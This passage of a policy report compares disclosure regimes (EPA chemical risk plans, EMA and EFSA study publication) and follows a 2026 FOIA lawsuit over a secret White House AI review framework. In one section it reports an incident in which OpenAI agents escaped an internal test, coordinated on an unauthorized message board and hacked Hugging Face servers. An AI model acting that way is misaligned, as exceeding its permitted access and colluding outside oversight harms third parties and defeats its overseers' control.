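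EPA also asked for comments on the harsher option of dropping the request right and keeping the tool offline permanently. The comment period ended on May 11, 2026. On August 7, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal, and Beveridge & Diamond reported that EPA expected to publish a final rule in late 2026.

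### How many people use each route

The reading-room figures in the table come from EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, a filing on the paperwork the rules create. The FOIA figure is EPA's count, as Earthjustice reports it.

| Route | What people can see | Who may use it | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reading rooms | Worst-case analyses | Anyone with photo identification | 36 visits in 2022–2024 |
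| State and local reading rooms | Worst-case analyses for local plants | Mainly local people | No visits at the agencies EPA contacted |
| Address lookup | Whether an address may be in a vulnerable zone | Anyone | About 322 inquiries a year (estimate) |
| FOIA request | The plans without the worst-case analyses | Anyone | At least 242 releases from 2015 to August 2022 |
| Request to the plant | Hazard information | People within six miles | None required before 2027 |

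The federal government set up 55 reading rooms, which together get about 12 visitors a year, mostly at EPA's headquarters in Washington. Earthjustice cites an EPA estimate that about 177 million Americans live in the worst-case zone of at least one plant.

People may visit so rarely because they do not care, but the rooms are also hard to use. EPA admits that even large states have few rooms, generally far from the communities at risk. Many people probably do not know that they live in a zone, just as most users of the AskREACH app had not known they could ask about chemicals in products. People can use the address lookup from home, and it gets far more inquiries than the reading rooms get visits, though both totals are tiny.

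FOIA releases averaged about 35 a year. Some requests come from state and local emergency services, and EPA thinks this may mean these services have trouble getting the information from the plants.

### Does hazard information help attackers?

The main security argument is that a national database would let someone who wants to cause mass casualties rank thousands of plants by the number of people within reach, anonymously and from abroad. Each fact might already be public somewhere, but without the database, collecting them would take time and might attract attention. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made a similar argument in its comments on the 2026 proposal, warning that published information can help terrorists and hostile states decide which infrastructure to attack.

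Supporters of disclosure reply that people cannot prepare for a danger they do not know about. A school, for example, needs to decide in advance whether to evacuate or seal its windows. Local emergency planning committees are supposed to help, but in a 2023 survey about 1,236 of them, roughly a third, were inactive or of unknown status. Chernila and Pacenza add that if a release would be catastrophic enough to attract terrorists, it is serious enough that neighbours need to know about it. This is a good argument against total secrecy, but it does not settle who should see what, because a neighbour needs the facts about only one or two plants and an attacker gains most from comparing many.

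Chernila and Pacenza also cite an explosion at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in March 2026. They argue that removing the data tool left neighbours and emergency crews without essential information. The argument is stronger for neighbours than for emergency crews, because fire departments are entitled to the complete analyses for official use, although they have to request them in advance.

There is little evidence that access has led to attacks. EPA cites a 2021 study of 84 deliberate incidents at chemical and petrochemical sites, which found no terrorist attack on such a site in North America since the 1970s, excluding pipelines and transport. EPA also says it knows of no new data linking the availability of sensitive plan data to crime. This is fairly reassuring about the ordinary contents of the plans, which EPA has released hundreds of times. It is much less informative about the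 worst-case analyses, because the government has kept them off the internet from the start, and the restrictions may be one reason nobody has misused them. Such attacks are also so rare that a few decades without one cannot rule out a small increase in risk.

The evidence for the benefits also has gaps. EPA's finding in 2000 that publication would reduce accidents was a forecast. Reported accidents at registered plants fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, but this happened before the data tool existed, and Earthjustice says the official count misses accidents that plants reported late. The evidence on preparedness is better. A 2020 research review and a 2025 update found that teaching people about an emergency beforehand improves their knowledge and their intention to act, especially if the training is intensive. This supports explaining hazards to neighbours, but a technical plan on a website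 may not have the same effect.

On balance, the case for publishing the plans' ordinary contents is strong, but there is too little evidence to settle whether the worst-case analyses should be published. The 2000 compromise is defensible in principle, but the government made the reading rooms so inconvenient that almost nobody goes.

### What could carry over to AI documents

AI developers also give security as a reason for redacting their risk reports, and supervised reading could open some of those passages to the public. Developers usually have a say in who reads the text in a confidential outside review, whereas a reading room would admit anyone with identification, including journalists the company dislikes. If the rules let visitors take notes, as they do for chemical plants, visitors could share what they learned. Few people would travel to such a room, but a dozen well-informed visitors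 a year could be valuable.

Supervised reading would not suit every part of an AI risk report. A chemical plant's worst-case analysis mainly estimates how far harm would spread, but an AI risk report might also describe how testers got dangerous help out of the model, and a reader could write down a method for defeating the safeguards in a few lines. A reading room would better suit test scores, failure rates and the developer's reasons for considering a model safe enough.

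The monthly limit would be harder to adapt. A criminal might compare reports to find the model with the weakest safeguards, much as a terrorist might compare plants. But only a few companies build frontier models, so a limit low enough to prevent this would also stop researchers from comparing reports.

The six-mile rule depends on the fact that a toxic cloud thins out as it travels. Harm from an AI model doesn't lessen with distance, so someone who lives next door to the developer's office is in no more danger than someone on another continent. A person in one country can use a model running in a second to attack a hospital in a third, and a model with public weights can run on anyone's computers.

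A legislature could define exposure in other ways, such as by giving access to businesses that build on a model or to operators of likely targets such as hospitals and power grids. An equivalent of the address lookup might let a hospital check whether its software runs on a model above a certain danger threshold. Special access for emergency officials would be the easiest feature to copy, since it depends on a person's job, not where they live. All of these would leave out ordinary residents, for whom EPA wrote the six-mile rule. A model used worldwide could harm any of them, so a right based on exposure would have to be open to everyone.

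## Medicine and food-safety studies: from request to publication

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for sale throughout the EU. In 2010 it began releasing companies' trial reports to anyone who asked, and in 2016 it began publishing some of them. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) refused to release the glyphosate studies and lost in court. Since 2021 it has had to publish companies' studies. These agencies allow the most direct comparison of requests and publication, because each has used both for the same kind of document, a company's own evidence that its product is safe.

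### Trial reports before 2010

A clinical study report is a company's full account of one trial, including the protocol, analysis plans and tables of results. It can run to thousands of pages. Researchers want these reports because disappointing trials are often not published in medical journals, and journal articles leave out a lot. A review based only on those articles can make a drug look better than it is.

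A German institute that assesses treatments routinely asks manufacturers for the reports, but the companies don't have to cooperate. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* (Wieseler, McGauran and colleagues, 2012) describes one refusal. The maker of the inhaled insulin Exubera declined to provide the reports, so in 2007 the institute asked the EMA, which also refused.

Researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Denmark obtained reports on two anti-obesity drugs after three years and a complaint to the European Ombudsman. According to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, the European Medicines Agency had justified withholding them by citing commercial interests, the lack of an overriding public interest and the administrative burden. It had also argued that the data would be worthless to the researchers after redaction.

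### Policy 0043: release on request

In November 2010 the EMA introduced Policy 0043 on access to its documents. The policy covers clinical study reports and most other documents the agency holds. Requesters must give their name and affiliation but not their purpose, according to *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, a review of how useful the reports are to academics. The EMA consults the company before releasing anything, and requesters have 15 working days to appeal a refusal.

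By November 19, 2012, the EMA had released about 1.66 million pages in response to 457 requests, according to *Transparency interrupted*. Doshi and Jefferson (2012), who had used the policy themselves, studied its first two years and found that the pharmaceutical industry had sent the most requests and received the most documents. They asked how the industry could still oppose open access to trial data when it was the main beneficiary. Kwoka found a similar pattern at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The EMA's later statistics list lawyers and consultants separately, but most of them came from the industry or worked for it.

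Requests rose from about 20 a month in the first two years to nearly twice that in the next six months, while the EMA's monthly output fell from around 70,000 pages to 44,000. At first, five employees handled requests alongside their other duties, but in September 2013 the agency set up a dedicated team of 12. Prescrire, a French journal on medicines that has sent the EMA requests since 1995, found the agency more open after the policy change but complained about a queuing system and documents that arrived in batches over several months.

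### What happened to twelve requests

In *Open data 5 years on*, Doshi and Jefferson (2016) logged 12 of their own requests to the EMA from January 2011 to June 2015. The table shows six of them.

| Subject of the request | Date | What they received | Weeks until complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oseltamivir (Tamiflu), an influenza drug | January 2011 | 16 study reports | 17 |
| Two influenza vaccines | October 2011 | 4 study reports, decision records and correspondence | 186 |
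| Antibiotics | February 2013 | Sections of 97 study reports | 112 |
| Adalimumab, an anti-inflammatory drug | April 2014 | 3 study reports | 49 |
| Bedaquiline, an antibiotic | April 2014 | 3 study reports and committee papers | 49 |
| Infringement procedures involving 48 medicines | April 2014 | Nothing | Refused |

Nine of the 12 requests were complete by June 2015, after a median of 43 weeks. Two were still open. The EMA initially refused four, for reasons such as ongoing legal proceedings or an unfinished regulatory procedure. The researchers appealed all four refusals and won three appeals, which added 3 to 33 weeks.

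The first release, on oseltamivir, had 25,453 pages and no redactions. All the later releases had some. The EMA mostly removed names and other details that could identify researchers or patients, though inconsistently. In some files it also removed test methods or the numbers of other studies, and a few redactions were so extensive that the requesters could not guess what was missing. Even so, they judged that eight of their 12 requests had got them what they asked for.

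Later releases also came in smaller pieces. A 2014 request about two vaccines and an antiviral drug had produced 22 batches in almost a year, averaging 289 pages each. The researchers had to reassemble single reports from several files, and they struggled to check every batch for unjustified redactions within the 15 days allowed for an appeal.

These requests came from two persistent experts who asked for very large files, so the median is weak evidence about a request for one short document. Outsiders often did not know what the EMA had, and that problem would carry over to AI. Doshi and Jefferson found the agency's lists of its holdings invaluable when it supplied them, and they proposed a public list for every medicine. An authority that holds AI risk documents could publish such a list even if it released the documents only on request.

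Despite its delays, the EMA released much more than its US counterpart, the FDA. The FDA treated clinical study reports, with few exceptions, as confidential commercial information that it could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2016 the EMA was the only regulator in the world that routinely released them, so a report that the FDA withheld could be available to anyone who asked the EMA for it.

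### The PTC and MSD rulings

Some companies tried to stop the releases in court. In November 2015 the EMA decided to give third parties partly redacted copies of a clinical study report on Translarna, a medicine from PTC Therapeutics, and toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine from MSD Animal Health and a related company, Intervet. The companies argued that a presumption of confidentiality covered the reports in full, so the EMA should have refused access without examining them page by page.

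The companies lost in the EU's General Court in 2018 and in the Court of Justice on 22 January 2020. *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on both judgments, explains that an authority may rely on a general presumption for certain categories of document, but can always examine the particular document instead, as the EMA had done.

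The Court also held that a company objecting to a release must explain how the release would specifically and actually harm its commercial interests. A general claim that somebody might misuse the data is not enough. The company must identify the sensitive passages and describe the nature, purpose and scope of the data in them before the authority decides, so the Court did not count witness statements that the companies supplied after the EMA's decision.

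The companies also argued that releasing the reports would interfere with future decisions on generic copies of their medicines. The Court answered that those decisions would be made in separate procedures, and that the EMA had already finished the procedures for which the companies submitted the reports. *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* (Bore, 2020), a law firm's note, points out that the Court disagreed with its own Advocate General, a legal adviser whose opinion had surprised many observers.

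Under the US *Argus Leader* ruling, by contrast, a company does not have to show substantial harm for its information to count as confidential. In the EU, a "confidential" stamp on every page of a developer's risk report would not give the authority a good reason to withhold it.

However, the rulings mainly help authorities that want to release documents. An authority that prefers secrecy can still rely on a presumption of confidentiality for the categories of document where the courts have accepted one. The litigation also took more than four years from the EMA's decision to the final judgment. A report on a medicine is still useful after that long if doctors still prescribe the medicine, but an AI developer could lose a similar case and still have delayed the document's release until nobody used the model.

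### Policy 0070: publication, a pause and a restart

The EMA adopted Policy 0070, on the publication of clinical data, in October 2014. It covered applications for new medicines from January 2015 and for new uses of existing medicines from July 2015 (Quigley, 2023, *Policy 0070 relaunch*, EMA presentation). The first reports went online in October 2016.

Companies prepare the versions for publication. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* cites joint guidance from the EMA and the heads of national medicines agencies on which parts of an application are commercially confidential and which are personal data. The EMA expects few commercial redactions. In 2023 it repeated that clinical documents should not contain commercially confidential information, according to *Recap of EMA's Policy 0070 Restart Webinar* by Certara, a company that advises drug developers. Companies also have to anonymize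 the reports, which is harder because a rare disease and a few dates may be enough to identify a patient. Canada's health ministry has similar regulations.

*Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* explains that the EMA puts a report online only after the agency's expert committee has made a recommendation and the European Commission has decided whether to authorize the medicine. Researchers can use the published report to check the evidence behind the decision, but not to influence the decision. Readers have to log in to the EMA's website to see the report.

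In December 2018 the EMA suspended the policy because Brexit was forcing it to move from London to Amsterdam and it had prioritised other work under its business continuity plan. It resumed publication in 2020 for COVID-19 medicines only. In December 2022 its management board agreed to a gradual restart, which began in September 2023 with medicines that contain a new active substance. The first package for these medicines appeared in January 2024.

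The next stage covers nearly all new applications, including those the EMA's committee rejected or the company withdrew, as well as major extensions of a medicine's use. According to Quigley (2024), in *Clinical data publication*, it excludes generics, biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines) and hybrids, which rely partly on another product's data. The EMA planned to start this stage in April 2025, but *Navigating the New EMA Policy 0070 Step 2*, a guide by the software company Instem, dates the launch to May.

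The pause lasted almost five years for most new medicines. The European Medicines Agency counts more than 1,800 older procedures in its publication backlog. Certara reports that in 2023 the agency had no plans to ask companies for the data on medicines authorized during the suspension. By 2025 the agency had a proposal for publishing data from older procedures. Until it publishes these reports, anyone who wants one has to request it. Doshi and Jefferson wrote in 2016 that the request policy would remain important "especially should the prospective policy falter".

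The EMA could stop publishing without anyone else's agreement because Policy 0070 was its own policy. The COVID-19 exception suggests that money and staff were not the whole explanation, since the agency found the capacity when public attention was intense. An AI developer that publishes system cards by choice can stop just as easily, and a legal duty with a deadline would reduce that risk. An authority that has to review every redaction before publication will build up a backlog if its staff doesn't grow with the workload. Reducing that risk requires a budget, or a rule that the company's version goes online first and the authority reviews it afterwards.

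### Food safety: publication before the assessment

EU food law follows that last approach. Regulation 2019/1381, known as the Transparency Regulation, came out of the controversy over glyphosate and has applied since March 2021. It covers products that need EFSA's assessment before they can go on sale, such as pesticides, food additives, genetically modified crops and novel foods. EFSA must publish each application and its supporting studies without delay once it has accepted the application as valid. Outside scientists can therefore read the studies while EFSA is still assessing the product, whereas reports under Policy 0070 are published only after the assessment has ended.

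The regulation also tries to prevent companies from hiding unfavourable results. Companies and laboratories must notify EFSA of every study they commission to support an application, including its title, scope and dates. If a notified study is missing from the application, EFSA can ask why. The public cannot see the list of notified studies until EFSA receives the application. *Fragmented Transparency* (de Boer, Morvillo and Röttger-Wirtz, 2023) compares the two agencies and notes that the equivalent duty for medicines applies only to clinical trials. A similar rule for AI could require developers to register dangerous-capability tests before running them, so that they could not omit an embarrassing result from the model report unnoticed.

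### How a company claims confidentiality

A company submits two versions of its application to EFSA, a complete one and one without the passages it considers confidential. EFSA publishes the second version at once and then examines the claims. Only four kinds of information can qualify:

- how the company makes the product
- commercial links between the applicant and a producer or importer
- the company's sources of supply, market shares and business strategy
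- the exact quantities of the product's ingredients

Manufacturing details and quantities do not qualify for confidential treatment if they are relevant to judging safety. The company must also show that release could harm it significantly. EFSA's benchmark is a loss of at least 5% of annual turnover, and a company that expects a smaller loss has to explain why it would still be significant. As a rule, the information must be less than five years old.

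EFSA has ten weeks to decide whether to keep a passage confidential. If it refuses, the company has two weeks to ask for a review, and the passage stays secret in the meantime. The company can also prevent publication by withdrawing its application. EFSA may release confidential information if urgent action is essential to protect health or the environment. Anything in its scientific conclusions about foreseeable effects on health or the environment is public in any case.

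A closed list gives a company less room to withhold information than a general right to claim trade secrets, and an AI rule would need the exception for safety. But the turnover test would work badly, because disclosing a single passage in a risk report is unlikely to cost a large technology company five percent of its revenue, while a start-up could reach that threshold by losing one customer.

Assessing confidentiality claims takes a lot of work. EFSA issued 90 confidentiality decisions in 2022 and 518 in 2025, according to its annual reports. The total has stabilized, which EFSA (2026) attributes to simpler procedures and additional staff. Industry groups still object. *Open industry letter on better EFSA performance* (2025), from FEFANA, the European association of specialty feed ingredient makers, describes study notification and confidentiality assessment as a disproportionate burden,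 especially for small companies.

A published study can still be unsound, so EFSA also has laboratories audited. In one of the 17 study audits completed by the end of 2025, the auditors could not confirm the laboratory's claim that it had followed the official standards for good practice. Readers could hardly have discovered this from the published study.

### Why requests did not decline

Requests to EFSA rose even after the studies went online. The agency had 255 requests in 2022, up 40% in three years, according to *Amendment of the EFSA Practical Arrangements on Public Access to Documents*, a presentation by its head of legal affairs (Detken, 2023). It handled 312 in 2025, the most in a decade.

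These totals do not show that publication failed. The rise may have begun before the regulation took effect, and without publication there might have been even more requests. The totals are probably also explained in part by many people wanting something other than a company's studies. The minutes of an EFSA meeting (2013) already recorded that requests focused more and more on draft documents. Most requests came from nongovernmental organizations, followed by journalists and then the food industry. Studies from before March 2021 also remain available only on request, unless EFSA has published them for another reason.

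Disputes over these requests are rare. Requesters challenged nine of EFSA's initial decisions in 2025, about one for every 35 requests, a much smaller share than at the European Commission. EFSA most often withheld material to protect personal data, and next most often to protect commercial interests. One possible reason for so few disputes is that EFSA now settles many arguments over commercial secrets when a company applies, before anybody has asked for the file.

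Delay remains a problem. In February 2021 a hunters' organization asked EFSA for documents on lead in ammunition, which it needed for a public consultation. EFSA extended the deadline several times, and because of the delay of more than seven months, the organization did not have the documents in time. The European Ombudsman found maladministration. In 2023 EFSA proposed that people making large requests could accept a narrower selection of documents and get it sooner. The drawback, according to Detken's presentation, is that the selection is incomplete.

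### What each route gave the public

The table compares the three arrangements.

| | EMA, on request (Policy 0043) | EMA, publication (Policy 0070) | EFSA, publication (Regulation 2019/1381) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In operation | Since 2010 | From 2016, mostly suspended from 2018 to 2023 | Since 2021 |
| Legal basis | Agency policy under the EU's general access law | Agency policy | Legislation |
| What opens | Almost any document someone asks for | Clinical reports on medicines within the policy's scope | Applications and supporting studies |
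| When | A median of 43 weeks after the request in Doshi and Jefferson's series | After the decision on the medicine | Once EFSA accepts the application as valid |
| Who acts first | The requester | The EMA and the company | The company and EFSA |

For the standard studies, publication is clearly better than access on request. Everyone gets them on the same day, without writing to anyone. Publication also covers medicines that the EMA rejected or the company withdrew, which few people would think of requesting. A researcher comparing 30 medicines does not have to manage 30 separate requests, each with its own batches and appeals.

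Requests can produce documents that Policy 0070 does not require the EMA to publish. Doshi and Jefferson obtained animal studies, periodic safety reports, decision records and correspondence this way. Requests can also cover reports on generics, which the policy excludes. These requests are slow too. *Requesting conflicts of interest declarations from the European Medicines Agency* describes a request made in February 2020 for the interests that the agency's experts had declared. The first batch arrived in November 2022, a wait of two years and five months even without the four months that the researchers attributed to a change in their own contact details. The EMA then warned them that declarations from before 2011 had never been on its website and that it might have to consult committee members who had since left.

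A legislature that requires publication therefore needs to preserve the right to request documents. When the Commission proposed the food-safety reform, ClientEarth's *Reform of the General Food Law* warned that the wording on publication could restrict access on request. The final regulation expressly states that the general access law and the rules on environmental information continue to apply. Without a similar provision, an AI law that requires a redacted model report could let an authority refuse requests for anything beyond the published version.

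Less is known about how readers use the published files. A systematic review of influenza drugs used the oseltamivir reports, which gave far more detail than any journal article had. Experience with voluntary data-sharing schemes, summarized in *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, suggests that researchers seldom try to confirm a trial's main result and more often carry out new analyses of the treatment or the disease. The public may benefit mostly through the work of a few specialists, and the same would likely be true of AI risk reports.

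### A finished trial and a changing model

A clinical study report describes a completed trial of a product that will usually stay the same for years, so its findings are still useful after a 43-week wait. In that time, an AI developer can retrain a model, change its safeguards or replace it, and a risk report may be wrong about the current version even if it was accurate when the developer wrote it. Developers would therefore need to publish dated updates that state which version each test covered.

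The reasons for redaction also differ. The EMA can usually protect patients by removing names, dates and identification numbers, which leaves the results readable. In an AI risk report, the result itself may be dangerous to publish, and anonymizing it would not make it safe. A larger share of the redactions would therefore require a judgement about security, which neither the EMA nor EFSA normally has to make.

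Medicines and food regulators also have more power over the documents than most AI authorities. A company that wants to sell a medicine or a pesticide must first submit its studies in a prescribed form, and the regulator reads the complete text before it rules on any redaction. Where developers can release a model without approval, an authority may never receive the full report, and would have to obtain it before it could apply disclosure rules like either agency's.

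## The 2026 request for the White House's rules on reviewing AI models

In June 2026 the White House ordered a voluntary review of the most capable AI models before release, though US agencies do not license AI models as they license medicines. The White House has not published the rules for that review. In August the nonprofit Protect Democracy, an experienced requester of government records, asked for the rules under the Freedom of Information Act, and on September 1 it sued in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*. The rules were a short, finished document, but twelve weeks after the request the government withheld every record that matched the final version of the rules.

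### The order and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, called for two programs. One is a framework under which developers let the government decide whether a new model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the government gets exclusive access for up to 30 days, and selected "trusted partners" can use the model before its general release. The other is a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure work with officials to find and fix software flaws. The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE.

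According to a summary on the legal website Mondaq, the order expressly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence, but developers may feel obliged to take part anyway because refusing could damage their reputation and attract national security scrutiny. They had just seen an example of such scrutiny on June 12, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed with the lawsuit, recounts that Mythos 5 returned first to an undisclosed group of trusted partners, and that BIS lifted the controls on June 30. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted.

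The White House met its own August 1 deadline for the framework but would not disclose what was in it, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. An official told Axios that the material was unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On August 4, officials went through the framework with selected companies. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

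Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-leaning and right-leaning groups called for the framework to be published. Stan also notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. These developers may never have to follow the framework, since it reportedly exempts open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). But they still compete with companies that know the rules, and they cannot check how far the exemption goes.

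Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to press accounts that Protect Democracy cites, the framework covers closed-source models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but it does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration review each model. During the review, the developer restricts its employees' access and keeps the model in a high-security environment that logs every use.

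### A short list of documents

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), both in the White House, and to BIS and the Treasury. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) lists six categories of records. For both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, it asks for the text or terms, the companies involved, and the legal authority.

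Protect Democracy could easily describe the main document it wanted, because officials had confirmed four days earlier that the framework existed and was finished. It also tried to avoid an argument over state secrets. Its *Complaint* (2026) explains that it wanted the procedures and terms but not the classified tests and thresholds that decide which models count as covered.

In each request, Protect Democracy asked for faster processing, which the Act allows if the requester is "primarily engaged in disseminating information" and the public urgently needs to know about something the government is doing. Courts had twice found that Protect Democracy met the first condition, and its newsletter has about 48,000 subscribers. A hospital that wanted the same document to plan its defences would not qualify on this ground and would have to wait for ordinary processing.

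| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Protect Democracy sends requests to four agencies |
| August 17 | ONCD replies that it will need more than 20 days because of limited resources; OSTP asks for delivery by other means |
| August 25 | Protect Democracy sends the request to OSTP again |
| September 1 | Protect Democracy sues and asks for a preliminary injunction |
| By September 15 | OSTP releases 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out |
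| September 15 | Protect Democracy narrows the request in a joint report to the court |
| October 30 | ONCD sends a letter and index withholding all 30 remaining records |

BIS and the Treasury did not reply within the ten days allowed for deciding whether to expedite the request. OSTP raised a procedural objection that restarted its deadline and caused an 18-day delay, although Protect Democracy says it had used the office's designated email address.

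Protect Democracy treated ONCD's reply as a refusal to process its request faster and appealed within two days. It then sued three days before the ordinary deadline for ONCD, BIS and the Treasury to answer. It did not have to wait for that deadline because a requester can challenge an agency for refusing or ignoring a request for faster processing, separately from the agency's decision on the documents.

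### What the lawsuit could speed up

Protect Democracy asked the court for a preliminary injunction ordering the agencies to finish their searches by September 15 and release all non-exempt records by September 30. Such injunctions are uncommon in freedom-of-information cases, but Protect Democracy's memorandum cites several that judges granted because the records would have lost most of their value after a certain date, such as the end of an impeachment trial or of the census.

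A case about AI models fits these precedents only partly. One of Protect Democracy's arguments rested on a date, because the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relies on were due to expire on September 30. But the group also argued that information about the framework becomes outdated every time a developer releases a model, which happens every few weeks or months. That describes frontier AI well, but a judge would have no obvious deadline to set. If courts accepted the argument, it would help almost anyone who requests a current AI risk document and qualifies for faster treatment.

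The lawsuit seems to have produced a quick first response. OSTP's 132 pages arrived within two weeks, and Protect Democracy shared them with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. Marcus reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that he learned little from them except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were part of the discussions. The public had learned far more from the leaks to reporters in early August.

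Protect Democracy then stopped asking which companies had joined GOLD EAGLE, and it asked only for the trusted partners rather than every company involved in the framework. It still asked for the framework's text, the legal authority for both programs, and the GOLD EAGLE terms that officials had given to AI companies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the parties also reached an agreement in September, and that the administration later refused to release the information despite that agreement.

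### Who wanted the rules, and by when

According to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), six people filed declarations supporting the injunction. They include a Protect Democracy lawyer and Josh Becker, a California state senator. Another, Justin Hendrix, identifies himself in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026) as the editor and chief executive of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit that publishes journalism on technology policy. The memorandum uses the declarations to describe several groups that needed the documents soon.

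State lawmakers were one such group. California's legislators were voting on AI standards and preparing to implement them without having seen the federal framework, so they could have unknowingly duplicated or contradicted it.

Investors and businesses were making commitments that would be hard to reverse, and they had no access to the rules. Two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing initial public offerings that could be among the largest ever. An investor would want to know whether the government could delay a company's next model by a month.

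Independent evaluators wanted to know whether the government was testing for the failures they were studying. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Evaluators could not tell whether the federal review would catch such behaviour, or whether the safeguards companies were developing in response would conflict with federal requirements.

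Congress had the firmest deadline, because legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats would expire on September 30 unless it renewed them. The protections come from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and a senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act. The deadline could still move, since the Senate had already passed a bill extending the protections to December 11.

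Protect Democracy had to prove urgency to win its injunction, so it had a strong reason to present these needs as pressing. But most of them are plausible, and they differ from those of the pollution consultants and investment researchers who dominate requests at some agencies. A single requester was acting for a wide range of people, and not every reader of the framework had to submit a declaration. Even if the government had released every page on October 30, the documents would have come a month after the original deadline in Congress.

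OpenAI voluntarily published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face incident on August 26, about six weeks after the incident by Protect Democracy's count. The government took twice as long to withhold a seven-page policy. Also on August 26, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their own analysis at OpenAI's invitation, based on about 1,300 agent transcripts. They described how roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and how some 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI chose what to publish and whom to invite, so this was not full disclosure, but it gave readers a detailed account of a serious failure.

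### Thirty records and sixty pages

ONCD's letter of October 30 covered all four agencies and came with a *Vaughn* index, which describes each withheld document and the legal grounds for withholding it, so that the requester and the judge can assess the claims without seeing the text. The table follows the account of the letter and index in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a small AI news site.

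| What Protect Democracy still wanted | What the index lists | Exemptions | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework's text | One seven-page document, dated July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 | National security, the 2015 cybersecurity law and privilege |
| The trusted partners | 28 records with 46 pages, dated June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 | The names come from confidential customer lists |
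| The legal authority for both programs | One seven-page draft of the executive order, dated May 24 | 5 | Privileged discussion with government lawyers |
| The terms of GOLD EAGLE | Nothing | – | – |

ONCD also stated that it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release.

The index gives the framework's title, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", and shows that it is short enough to read in 15 minutes. The 28 partner records are emails to AI labs, plus one letter from the Commerce Department, that identify organizations cleared for early access to a model. The first is dated June 25, more than a month before the framework was complete, so officials were approving partners while still writing the rules. The last is dated September 17, two weeks into the lawsuit. These dates support Protect Democracy's argument that the government was applying secret rules while the public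 waited.

The lack of any GOLD EAGLE terms is harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody wrote them down, or another agency has them. The Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon helped launch the clearinghouse, but Protect Democracy had not sent a request to either.

### Does national security justify withholding the framework?

Protect Democracy reads the executive order as classifying only the benchmarking process, the tests that determine which models the government should review. The section on the voluntary framework does not describe the framework as classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* similarly describes the order's assessment of models' cyber capabilities as classified and treats the selection of trusted partners separately.

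ONCD, by contrast, wrote that unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The two positions may be closer than they look. A framework can be mostly procedural and still contain a few sentences that reveal a classified threshold, such as how much hacking ability triggers a review. A hostile government could also learn from the framework where reviewers keep an unreleased model and who has access to it.

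These concerns could justify removing passages, but they are a weaker reason to withhold all seven pages. The public executive order already describes the 30-day access period and the role of trusted partners. The framework presumably repeats some of this, and releasing those parts would do no damage. An official had called the finished document unclassified days after the date on it. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been wrong, but a court would have good reason to ask which.

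The preview for companies is less conclusive, because officials can share sensitive information with selected people without making it public. But it shows that the government trusted some outsiders with the text, which makes it harder to argue that the text is too dangerous for anyone outside the government to read.

The government's other two grounds for withholding the framework also have weaknesses. Exemption 5 normally protects advice that officials exchange before a decision, not the rule they finally adopt. The White House had described the framework as complete, which suggests that it was a final rule. However, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that companies met in Washington on August 4 to review "the current draft", so the government could argue that the July 31 version was still under discussion. The government also invoked the privilege for presidential communications, which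 can be broader, but that claim is less convincing once officials have shown the communication to several companies.

For Exemption 3, the government relied on the 2015 cybersecurity law. That law protects information companies share about cyber threats, while the framework is a document the government wrote for companies. If a court accepted such a broad reading, an AI developer might be able to shield much of a risk report by submitting it as information on cyber threats, and the agency would not have to show that releasing it would cause any harm.

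### Trusted partners and customer lists

The government's commercial argument is stronger. Developers usually keep their customer lists private, and a list given to ONCD under a promise of secrecy would probably meet the Supreme Court's test for confidential information. Security is also a reasonable concern. Organizations with early access to a model that is good at hacking would be attractive targets for anyone trying to steal it, and a list of them might help an attacker choose one, just as a list of the most dangerous chemical plants might.

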